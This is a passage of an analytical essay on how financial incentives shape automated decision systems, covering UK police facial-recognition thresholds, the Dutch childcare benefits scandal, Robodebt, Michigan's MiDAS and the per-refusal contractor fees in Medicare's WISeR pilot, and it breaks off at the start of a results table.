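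Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They had released him without charge. Thames Valley Police later wrote that bias in the software might have led to his later arrest. But the force denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had compared the pictures themselves, a check that should have protected him.

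Two months earlier, South Wales Police had paid damages to a Black man whom officers wrongly arrested in a stalking case. He had been 32nd on a list of possible matches. A threshold might have removed him from the list, but a rule that operators look only at the first ten matches would also have excluded him.

Two arrests are too few to show how often the checks fail. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary examined face searches at the Home Office's request and published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of them. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and required further enquiries. Some did too little to corroborate matches, and in a few cases officers relied on them so heavily that they took inappropriate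 action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly match people from ethnic minorities.

According to CaraComp's account of the inspection, police did not always record their searches. That weakens the NPCC's count of zero wrongful arrests, since a force with no record of a search may not know that it led to a wrongful arrest. The inspectors' findings mean that c was larger than the forces' argument assumed, though they do not make the lower threshold wrong in every investigation.

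Regulators had little chance to raise any of this in 2024. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office, which enforces data protection law, about the bias despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government also promised a statute and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

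### Thresholds that police do publish

Police have been more open about live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested the NEC system that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that Tony Mansfield, one of the laboratory's scientists, told Parliament that the system began to show a bias against Black people at low thresholds. He said he believed that the police did not use such settings.

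The government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026) lists a threshold of 0.64 for each use of the cameras at the port of Holyhead, along with the number of correct and incorrect alerts. This system and the PND use different algorithms and their scores are not comparable, so the lower number does not mean a laxer setting than the PND's 0.80. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true.

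A force can also stop using a system when it doubts a setting. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). One reason police treat live cameras differently from PND searches may be that a false alert in the street embarrasses them at once, because officers stop the wrong person in public. Someone wrongly returned as a candidate in a PND search usually never finds out, so the police have less reason to count the harm.

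### Leads or value for money

The NPCC changed its threshold twice in two months, and its own documents connect the second change to the forces' complaints about lost leads. This is unusually good evidence of why a deployer moved a threshold. But neither the quoted parts of the documents nor the government's *Summary* mentions a promised saving or a need to show that the software was worth its price.

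Other evidence makes that motive less likely. Wilding asked six forces, the Home Office and the NPCC for any assessment of whether live facial recognition was cost-effective, and all replied that they had not made one. Organisations under pressure to prove value for money usually try to calculate it. Lindsey Chiswick, then the NPCC's lead on facial recognition, did tell the High Court that an arrest by traditional methods cost 53.9% more than one using live recognition, but that figure counted officers' hours and left out the price of the technology.

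The wish to solve crimes explains the reversal well enough, and forces would probably have made the same complaint about software that cost them nothing. There was also a push for more searches. The government commissioned the test alongside work to increase face searching significantly. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and search for every available image before closing a case, but that advice came after the reversal, so it cannot have caused it.

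The police case and the invented agency both have a number that rises when the software makes more mistakes. A search that returns only strangers still counts towards the 56%, just as a wrongly refused claim counts towards a booked saving. But while the agency keeps the money when it refuses a valid claim, false leads waste detectives' time, which gives the police their own reason not to let the threshold fall too far.

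## Welfare fraud systems whose savings were budgeted in advance

Unlike the British police, officials at the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, estimated the savings from new checks before introducing them. The authority's Benefits department pays an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Two parliamentary inquiries obtained internal files and questioned the people responsible. Their reports, both from the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), are *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) and *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024).

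### The business case of August 2013

Parents receive the childcare allowance in monthly advances based on their own estimates, and the Benefits department works out the correct amount after the year ends. Parents must pay part of the childcare bill themselves, which is called the personal contribution. Low-income families get the largest allowances, so they have the most to repay if the department decides they were not entitled to the money.

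In April 2013, a television programme exposed a gang that had used fake addresses to collect other Dutch benefits. Less than two weeks later, the department was using a risk classification model that staff had finished and tested over a holiday weekend. That August, officials set out what this model and four other measures would cost and save. The table comes from the Belastingdienst's *Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen* (2013):

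| € million | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | Each year from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fall in benefits paid | 22.1 | 245.6 | 234.6 | 122.8 |
| Tax authority staff | 0.0 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 14.8 |
| Tax authority IT and other costs | 0.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| Interior ministry costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Reserve for municipalities | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Net saving | 16.1 | 212.6 | 201.6 | 89.8 |

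Officials expected the five measures to hold up 251,000 applications a year before the department paid any advance. Estimates of the model's share ran from 40,000 to 200,000, so they used the midpoint of 120,000. The other measures were aimed at groups such as applicants unknown to the tax authority and people with no current address. For most of these applications, officials assumed that 40% would come from people who turned out not to be entitled. About 78,000 would concern childcare, at an average of €4,000 a year, which gives

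78,000 × €4,000 × 0.4 ≈ €125 million

and this is almost exactly what officials entered for childcare in 2014. From 2016 they halved the figure. Without the new checks, they reasoned, the department would have found the same errors after the end of the year and recovered half of the money anyway.

A hit rate of 40% means that six in every ten flags are false positives, and officials planned for this. Of the model's 120,000 flags a year, 72,000 would fall on applications from people who were entitled to the money. Those people could wait three months for an advance, or six if the department extended the period, and some would have to bring documents to a counter under the motto "No show, no money". The table does not include the cost of the wait to these applicants.

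The Belastingdienst called a 40% hit rate a conservative estimate. In a pilot, the hit rate had risen from 30% in April to more than 85% in June. But the department could determine entitlement only after the end of the year, so some of the June hits may have been people who had not yet provided their papers. The financial case hardly depended on a high hit rate. With only 40,000 flags from the model and a hit rate of 30%, the plan still projected a net saving of €30 million a year.

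### An estimate with a penalty attached

The extra work cost €33 million a year, of which €25 million went to the tax authority. The ministries responsible for childcare and housing benefits each paid half, and they wanted the money back through benefits that the department did not pay out. If the savings fell below €33 million a year, the tax authority had to compensate the ministries. These terms appear in *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister-President* (2020), a written exchange between Leijten, an opposition MP, and Van Huffelen, the junior finance minister.

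That floor was only about a quarter of the €122.8 million forecast, so the department had little reason to worry about missing it if it trusted its own forecast. To track progress, officials planned to record the number of applications they stopped, the sums involved, the hit rate and the number of fines. The business case included no plan to measure how long entitled families waited or how many of them fell into debt. From 2014 to 2018, the department reported its results to the ministries in a "fraud monitor".

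The money also paid for four new teams with about 100 staff, who mainly handled applications that the model had flagged. According to the Tweede Kamer, the teams found little fraud but still had to earn back their cost. They therefore began looking for incorrect applications, especially among those with a high risk score. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the department until 2018, told the earlier inquiry that "fraud business case" had been a poor name, since the proceeds came from regular work such as refusing people who were not entitled. The name still mattered to the parents, because the department often treated a mistake as fraud.

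### How the department made up a shortfall

By September 2018, the department saw that it might miss its €25 million share. Managers had wanted to drop the business case for some time, partly because they no longer trusted how it measured proceeds. They needed the ministries' consent and thought it would be easier to get after a successful year. Monique van de Bospoort, the manager responsible for the teams, testified that "you sit a little more comfortably at the table" if you have met the target.

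So the managers ordered 2,000 extra checks on families who received more than €20,000 a year in allowances. The department called this group "high allowance, high risk", and by definition it consisted of people on low incomes. Van de Bospoort told the inquiry that any group of applications contains some that are wrong, and that a wrong application from this group adds more to the proceeds.

The teams did not have enough people for this, so managers took staff from the section that handled objections. The business case had budgeted for counter staff, telephone staff and people to impose fines, but not for anyone to handle objections. In December 2018, on her second day as the new director, Agaath Cleyndert had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. The delay pushed them into the following year, and the Tweede Kamer pointed out that this helped the business case, because it delayed reversing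 wrongful repayment demands.

The department had promised a sum in savings, and its managers were answerable for it. They changed whom they checked and how quickly they heard objections, and one manager said under questioning that they did this to reach the sum. Few deployers have left such clear evidence of the pressure to justify a system. However, the evidence concerns the last months of 2018, after most of the harm to parents had happened.

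Section 8.5 of the 2024 report describes business cases of this kind as a perverse incentive in themselves, because they encouraged officials to keep checking until they reached the financial target. The summary goes further, concluding that the expected proceeds led officials to search for extra cases of fraud "even if they were not there". The department's evidence supports this if "fraud" means deliberate deception, which the teams rarely found. Officials did find real but often trivial errors, which the rules then made extremely expensive, and the evidence does not show that they invented any.

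The inquiry found a second example at the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. In its business case, the agency promised €43 million net and counted repayments as proceeds. It then began to take earnings directly from payroll records, so claimants could no longer misreport them. This was an improvement, but it left less fraud to find and made the promised sum harder to reach. The Benefits department had the same difficulty in 2018, when preventing more incorrect applications left it with less to report as savings.

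Budgeting the money in advance also made mistakes harder to undo. In November 2014, a court ruled that fines for benefit offences had to be proportionate. The UWV wanted to revise every fine since January 2013. About €40 million in fines was at stake. Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, refused. According to ministry documents, he did so because the law did not require the revision, it would set a precedent and it would cause a budget shortfall.

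### The government's answer

An advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner called the funding arrangement a form of moral corruption. It compared an organisation that needed refusals to balance its budget to a corrupt official who topped up their salary with the fines they imposed. Alexandra van Huffelen, the junior minister, agreed in the answers to Leijten, calling the arrangement understandable but undesirable because the budgeted amount could become a target for staff.

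In the same document, Van Huffelen defended business cases in general. She said that ministries are expected under Dutch law to weigh costs against benefits, and that the estimated proceeds "as such" were an indication of the results to expect, not targets. Frans Weekers, the junior minister in 2013, likewise told the 2020 inquiry that there was nothing wrong with a business case if nobody treated it as a target.

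This is a fair description of an ordinary forecast, but the tax authority had to pay if the savings fell short, so its staff had good reason to treat the forecast as a target, whatever it was called. The ministries could have asked for the same estimate and annual report without that requirement.

### Whom the model selected

The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and combined several dozen indicators into a risk score. For the childcare allowance, these included the applicant's income, whether they were single and how old their citizen service number was. A number issued long after someone's birth suggests that they immigrated. Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority later found the use of this indicator discriminatory and fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful processing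 of nationality data.

Experienced staff had proposed the indicators, but the department never tested whether they were valid. Deloitte, a consultancy that helped build the model, warned in 2016 that the department did not retrain the model regularly or properly understand what a risk score meant. The model was originally meant to find applications with a high chance of error, but officials used it to fight fraud. Some applicants may be more likely to make errors but no more likely to commit fraud, such as a single parent who misestimates irregular working hours.

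In 2019, the department shared figures on the families it had selected as high allowance, high risk. In the highest-risk group, 87% were single parents, compared with 14% of other families; 82% had an income below €20,000, compared with 7%; and 21% were not Dutch nationals, compared with fewer than 5%. The gap is partly because the benefit pays poorer families more. But the Tweede Kamer concluded that this selection rule and the model reinforced each other, and that the department kept checking the same people. Officials would then have found more errors in those groups simply because they checked them more often.

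### What happened to the parents

Officials could ask a selected parent for contracts, timesheets and proof of payment. If they found an error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the personal contribution, they usually reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which the department called the "all or nothing" approach. Suppose a parent received €15,000 and failed to pay €500 of the personal contribution. A proportionate rule might have cost them about €500, but under "all or nothing" they owed the full €15,000, even though the money had already gone to the childcare provider.

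Parents without the label of "malice or gross negligence" could ask for a repayment plan that suited their income, but those with it had to clear the debt in 24 equal instalments, which would be €625 a month in this example. Those who could not pay risked losing their car or home. According to an internal memo, the authority turned down about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan because of this label.

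The tax authority gave the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 onwards. The government later concluded from a random sample that 94% of the labels could no longer be considered correct. According to the House of Representatives, this was because officials had not properly recorded why they applied the label, there was no evidence of abuse, or officials had not properly told the parent why they suspected abuse. The figure therefore does not mean that 94% of these parents had made no mistake. It is also not the model's error rate, since officials applied the label at a later stage. There are indications that for a time they labelled everyone who owed more than €3,000. If so, they judged guilt by the size of a debt that the all-or-nothing approach had determined.

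Whole groups of parents also lost their allowance at once. In 2013, the tax authority set up a small team called CAF (its Dutch initials) to investigate organisers of fraud, such as dishonest childminding agencies. In the CAF 11 case, officials decided on 10 April 2014 to stop the allowance of about 302 parents who used one agency. Investigators first visited the agency's office in late May, and the authorities afterwards concluded that there was no evidence of fraud there. Managers spoke of such groups as 80% bad and 20% good. Hans Blokpoel, who led the team, admitted that the percentages were an assumption and said he had meant them as a warning that innocent people would suffer.

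### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) argues that the tax authority had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its data-driven methods, including the model, and so prove that they were efficient. This gave officials an incentive "to seize as many funds as possible", whether or not the accusations were correct.

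The compensation clause supports the first half of this claim, and the extra checks in 2018 show officials acting on the incentive. But the requirement applied to the whole package of measures, and the model accounted for fewer than half of the expected stops. Nobody had to prove that the model itself worked, which may have been worse than requiring proof, because a poor model could stay in use as long as the package met its target. The business case also relied mainly on withholding advances, although repayment demands did the most damage to families. The authority had to reach a fixed sum, which is a weaker incentive than a share of everything it could take. In 2018 it was trying to reach €25 million, and there is no documentary evidence that the managers wanted to exceed that.

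The harshest rules predated both the model and the business case. In 2009, the department asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel the whole allowance when a parent had not paid the personal contribution. The lawyer saw room for a proportionate reduction and described the strict reading as only "arguable". The department chose the strict reading, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it until October 2019. In notes from 2019, officials also mentioned 93,000 outstanding claims from before 2013 labelled as malice or gross negligence.

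CAF 11 began with two reports from a municipal health service in 2011, so the model did not start that investigation either. The model still had some influence on group investigations. The department added the model's scores to tips about possible fraud, and the CAF team used them to check whether a suspicious agency had many high-risk clients.

Nobody can calculate the model's share of the harm. The finance ministry could not give the 2024 inquiry the model, its inputs or the results of its runs, so the inquiry could not reconstruct how it had worked. But the order of events allows a rough division between the effects of the model and those of the all-or-nothing rule. The model helped to determine who came under suspicion, and it directed that suspicion at single parents, poor families and people without Dutch nationality. The rule then turned small errors into debts of tens of thousands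 of euros. If the department had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents had received in error, many of them would have had a few unpleasant months instead of years of poverty. Dropping the model and keeping the rule would still have ruined some families, though fewer or different ones. Amnesty does not attribute all the harm to the discriminatory practices it describes.

The business case probably did most of its damage by increasing the number of checks while this rule was in force. Officials had adopted the rule four years earlier, so the business case cannot have been their reason for adopting it.

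The investigators' union, NCF, also blames the law. Its *Het verhaal van het CAF-team* (2023) argues that the CAF team had only about twelve full-time posts and no power to stop or reclaim anyone's allowance. The Benefits department put CAF codes on its own cases, including some unrelated to the team, so parents thought the team had pursued them. In the union's view, politicians designed a system of large, unchecked advances because it was cheap to run, then demanded harsh enforcement when it went wrong.

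The union is right about the team's formal powers, which the 2020 inquiry also described, and right that the problems began before 2013. But the person who ordered the stop in CAF 11 sat on the department's enforcement management team and also worked for CAF, so the management team and CAF were less separate than the union suggests. The team's weekly reports also showed a prejudice against parents. The union makes a stronger case that about thirty employees should not be blamed for a national scandal than that they did nothing wrong.

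The Dutch debate is now about whether to resume such checks. The 2024 inquiry accepted that risk-based selection can work if officials test the indicators and also check random samples. *Motie van het lid Van Eijk* (June 2025) proposed that the government restart intensive monitoring as soon as possible, with legal safeguards and a focus on organised abuse.

### Robodebt

Governments in Australia and Michigan also made false accusations on a large scale, but their systems followed simple rules instead of using models trained on data. These cases are still relevant because a government can count the money it demands as savings regardless of how the computer produced the demand. Simple rules also make the causes of errors easier to see.

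The Australian scheme, later known as Robodebt, began in 2015. It compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records often showed only a total for the year. If a person did not supply better evidence, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 a fortnight. The student had truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but the system would treat the A$500 a fortnight as undeclared income and calculate a debt.

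Officials had used averaging before, but they had more often asked employers for payslips. Robodebt left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes for work done years earlier. The savings depended on this change, because officials could not have handled nearly as many cases if they had to obtain payslips for each one. The federal budget of May 2015 counted on saving about A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained the scheme, and later budgets expanded it.

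Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had already advised in late 2014 that using averaged income in this way was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet a few months later omitted this advice. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. In 2018, an outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in a draft, which officials never asked it to finalise. The government did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court.

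The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had misled cabinet about the need for new legislation. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of the lengths to which public servants had gone "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", which directly links the promised saving to the officials' conduct. However, the budget figure was itself partly a result of ministers' wish to look tough on welfare cheats.

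According to the Commission, the government expected the scheme to save about A$4.7 billion, but it saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and then unwind. Under a 2021 class action settlement in the Federal Court, the government agreed to refund what it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. The court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025, after an appeal prompted by the Commission's findings, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

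### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, at a cost of about $47 million. The system searched for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It then sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not reply within ten days, or gave an answer the rules treated as an admission, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case.

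By August 2015, MiDAS had made about 40,000 fraud findings on its own. The agency first re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 93%. When it completed its review in 2017, it put the error rate for all the fully automated findings at 85%. Staff had played some part in roughly 22,600 other cases, and 44% of those were wrong. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, though still indefensible for accusations of fraud, and the cases may also have differed in other ways.

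A claimant whom the agency found guilty had to repay the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of four times the amount. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $5,000 faced a demand for $25,000 before interest. The agency could also seize wages and tax refunds. The penalties and interest went into a state fund that helped pay for the agency's administration. The fund's balance rose from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators used some of the money to balance the state budget.

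The agency thus profited from its false positives, at least until it had to give the money back. It is less clear whether it tolerated them for that reason. No manager in Michigan has testified, as Van de Bospoort did, that colleagues chose whom to check in order to reach a sum. The agency had also cut its staff by about a third, which may explain just as well why nobody read the files. After the state's supreme court allowed claimants to sue for damages in 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

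## Paying contractors a share of refused claims

The pressure on the Dutch tax authority eased once it reached the fixed sum required of it, but a contractor paid a share of every refused claim earns more with each refusal. Since January 2026, the US government has paid contractors this way in part of Medicare, its health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

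### Permission before treatment

Under prior authorization, a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. The insurer checks the request and medical records against its coverage rules, and if it refuses, it will not pay. The aim is to prevent unnecessary or inappropriate care. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) explains that private insurers use prior authorization routinely, including those running Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has rarely used it. According to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*, prior authorization applied to less than 1% of spending in 2023 under Part B, which covers doctors' services, outpatient care and equipment.

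The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, as a pilot due to run until the end of 2031. In each state, a technology company uses AI and its own clinicians to review requests for 13 services, such as steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) describes the pilot as one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

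Doctors can treat a patient without asking for approval first, but under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), Medicare then holds the claim until the company has reviewed it. If the company has already refused a request, Medicare automatically denies the claim. CMS is the deployer, but it has handed both the software and, in effect, the decision to its contractors.

### The fee for a refusal

The guide sets out the payment in four steps. CMS starts with a regional benchmark, B, which is the average amount Medicare paid in that state for a treatment that included the service, usually over the previous 12 months. It leaves out the patient's share of the bill. It then applies a discount, d, equal to the share of claims for that service that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, because the pilot did not produce those savings. The contractor gets 25% of what remains, multiplied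 by a quality adjustment, q:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

The adjustment is 100% for a contractor that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60% to 84%, and 90% for any lower score. With a benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 10%, a contractor earns $450 per refusal at the highest adjustment, $405 at the lowest, and nothing for an approval. When the contractor refuses a claim after treatment, CMS uses the amount it would have paid on that claim instead of the benchmark.

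CMS pays once per patient and service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request. It pays nothing if the contractor approves a resubmission made within 120 days, or if an appeal against the denied claim succeeds. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling the account, and it takes the money back if an appeal succeeds later. It can advance half of the expected payment before the resubmission deadline.

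The benchmark is the spending that CMS records as averted when a claim is refused. But a patient who cannot get an injection may end up having surgery at Medicare's expense, and this does not change the contractor's fee.

### When refusing pays

Suppose, for simplicity, that a service costs $2,000, the contractor gets 15% of that for each refusal, and reviewing a request costs $40. CMS applies no discount or quality adjustment, and no refusal is reversed. A hundred requests then cost the contractor $4,000, and each refusal earns $300. The contractor breaks even if it refuses

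$40 / $300 ≈ 13%

of requests. At the pilot's actual rate of 25%, the fee is $500 and the break-even point falls to 8%. The price of the service has an even larger effect:

| Price of the service | Fee at 15% | Break-even refusal rate | Fee at 25% | Break-even refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $45 | 89% | $75 | 53% |
| $2,000 | $300 | 13% | $500 | 8% |
| $10,000 | $1,500 | 2.7% | $2,500 | 1.6% |

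On these assumptions, a contractor would lose money on cheap services unless it refused most requests for them, but a few refusals of expensive ones could cover its costs. It does not need to break even on each service separately.

A contractor can make money without refusing valid requests if enough requests are improper. CMS chose services that it suspected doctors of overusing, and its request for applications cited an estimate that about 25% of US health spending is waste. If a quarter of requests for the $2,000 service were improper, a contractor that refused only those would make $8,500 per hundred requests at the 25% payment rate. But one purpose of the pilot is to discourage improper requests. If their share fell to 5%, a contractor that still refused only improper requests would lose $1,500 per hundred. It would then have to review more cheaply, accept the loss or start refusing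 valid requests. Dutch officials had a similar problem when better prevention left them with less fraud to report.

In a doubtful case, the contractor's calculation resembles that of the invented agency that booked every refusal as a saving. Suppose that refusing costs the contractor another $60 for a clinician's time and the handling of any resubmission. With a fee of $500, refusing is profitable unless the chance of a reversal is at least 88%. The patient's need for the treatment affects this calculation only if it makes a reversal more likely.

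Paying contractors a share of the savings also has a benefit, because it gives them a financial reason to look for unnecessary services. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they have a financial reason to provide too many. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, the regional companies that normally process Medicare claims have little financial reason to find these unnecessary services, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. Paying a share of the savings would work well if the safeguards ensured that wrong refusals were reliably reversed.

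### Which wrong refusals would stand

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards meant to discourage inappropriate refusals. One requires a licensed clinician to review every case before the contractor refuses it. Approvals do not need this review and so take less work, which gives the contractor some reason to approve. But the clinician works for the company that collects the fee. Some health insurers have also weakened this kind of check by setting targets for how closely their own reviewers follow a prediction.

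Human review appears to have changed many outcomes in Texas. AASM, an American society for sleep medicine, reports a Washington Post analysis in which 62% of Texas requests won approval at first and 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that initially failed. The remaining refusal rate, 16%, was double the 8% in Medicare Advantage nationally. A higher rate is expected in a pilot that targets suspect services, so the comparison cannot show how many refusals were wrong.

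CMS also audits decisions and scores contractors on accuracy and speed, but the worst possible score costs a contractor only a tenth of its fees. In the example, a contractor with a perfect score that refuses 20 of every 100 requests collects $10,000, while one with the worst score that refuses 23 collects $10,350. CMS can also withhold payment altogether or remove a contractor from the pilot. These are stronger threats, but they depend on the agency noticing the errors and being willing to act on them.

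According to CMS, the single payment per patient and service encourages contractors to decide correctly the first time, because they bear the cost of every resubmission. This is a good argument when the doctor keeps resubmitting. But under the guide's definitions, a request made more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new, so the contractor could apparently earn a second fee by refusing it. If the contractor approved it instead, it would still keep the fee for the first refusal, even though the patient had waited four months for a treatment that met the rules.

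A contractor would similarly seem to keep its fee for refusing the first doctor's request if the patient changed doctors and the second doctor's request was approved, because the guide defines a resubmission as a request from the same provider.

Appeals protect even fewer patients. A refused request can't be appealed directly. The doctor has to provide the treatment, submit a claim that Medicare will deny, and then appeal the denial. Few doctors are likely to implant an expensive device on those terms, and a patient who never has the treatment has no claim to appeal. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* mentions an Oklahoma cattle farmer, Curry, who was considering going to Kansas for future treatments to avoid the approval process.

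Wrong refusals are therefore most likely to stand when the patient gives up, pays privately or settles for another treatment, or when the doctor's office lacks the time to resubmit. Contractors may also refuse a request because of technical errors or missing information. The contractor earns nothing if the doctor corrects the paperwork in time, but can earn the full fee if the office lets the matter drop.

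Another of the pilot's rules works against needless refusals. Doctors who make at least ten requests in an assessment period and have 90% of them approved can skip review for at least a year. In the example, a contractor loses money on any doctor whose requests it refuses less than 8% of the time, so it would save money by exempting most of these doctors. It may also set a more lenient standard than 90%. But the contractor's own decisions determine who qualifies, so one that wrongly refuses many requests will exempt fewer doctors.

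### The first months

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the roughly 1,000 pages that EFF released in September. Two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved. Contractors were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but EFF found that they missed this deadline for many requests and left one unanswered for 83 days.

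A second release in October included letters from CMS to four of the six contractors. Hanson quotes from them in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some of them for 23 days. Two weeks later it warned Innovaccer, in Ohio, that it could withhold payments because the company's online portal was still not working after an extension. It told Zyter, in Arizona, that doctors and patients had received no decision letters.

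The letter to Virtix, dated 17 March, is the most relevant to the fee. In it, CMS complained of blank or incomplete decision letters and of "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance. CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix, and the stated reason, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), was that the company had missed the 72-hour deadline. A missed deadline is easier to prove than a wrong refusal, because it can be proved from timestamps without having another clinician review the file.

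Genzeon replied that it took "full responsibility" and had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter, which had joined about a month after the others, blamed a compressed start. It said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review, and that it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. Hanson found no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer in the release.

A rushed launch explains the delays better than fee-chasing does, since contractors earn nothing from a request they haven't decided. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. It called this "the only path available" because CMS would not postpone the launch. The plan would have earned the company nothing from those requests, which suggests that it did not care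 only about maximising refusals.

Refusal rates also varied between contractors, although all six are paid under the same formula. Virtix refused more than half of the requests it decided, while the refusal rate in Texas after human review was 16%. Something besides the fee must account for much of that gap, perhaps the companies' software, their reading of the rules or the mix of services in each state. In the first months, many doctors may also have sent incomplete records because they did not yet know what the contractors wanted.

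CMS probably has the figures that would settle some of this. In a June 2026 letter, a group of House members complained that the agency had released no comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026). Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that a spokesperson for Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, referred a reporter's questions to CMS, which did not respond. The most useful figure would be the share of refusals that independent clinicians judged wrong, including refusals that nobody challenged.

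The contract clearly shows a financial incentive to refuse, since CMS wrote the fee for each refusal into it. The accounts of the records published so far do not quote any message in which a contractor's staff discuss refusing more requests to earn more. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) argue in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that the records justify stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. Such limits can be justified without proving a contractor's motive, because patients can also lose necessary care through incompetence.

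### What patients waited for

Hospitals in Washington State have given the most detailed public account of the effect on patients. The state's hospital association surveyed 16 of them in April, and Senator Maria Cantwell's office published the results in its *Snapshot Report*. Patients were waiting four to eight weeks for procedures, up from about two weeks. At the University of Washington's medical system, approvals took 15 to 20 days, even for urgent cases that had once taken a day. Almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal steroid injections.

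Hospitals earn money from these procedures, and Cantwell is a Democratic opponent of the pilot, so neither is a neutral source. Sixteen hospitals in one state also cannot represent all six states, particularly when that state had the contractor whose refusals CMS had questioned. But CMS itself confirmed in its letters that decisions were late and decision letters were missing.

One patient in the report, Michael Edgerly, is a 78-year-old former mailman with severe back pain. Virtix refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application. While he waited, he could not drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but was turned down while the appeal was under way.

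Under the formula, a reversal like this one cancels the contractor's fee but doesn't compensate the patient for the lost weeks. The contractor pays nothing for those weeks beyond the cost of the extra review.

### Fewer injections

In October 2026, the medical journal JAMA published a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the pilot states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the main figures:

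| Services | Change in pilot states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
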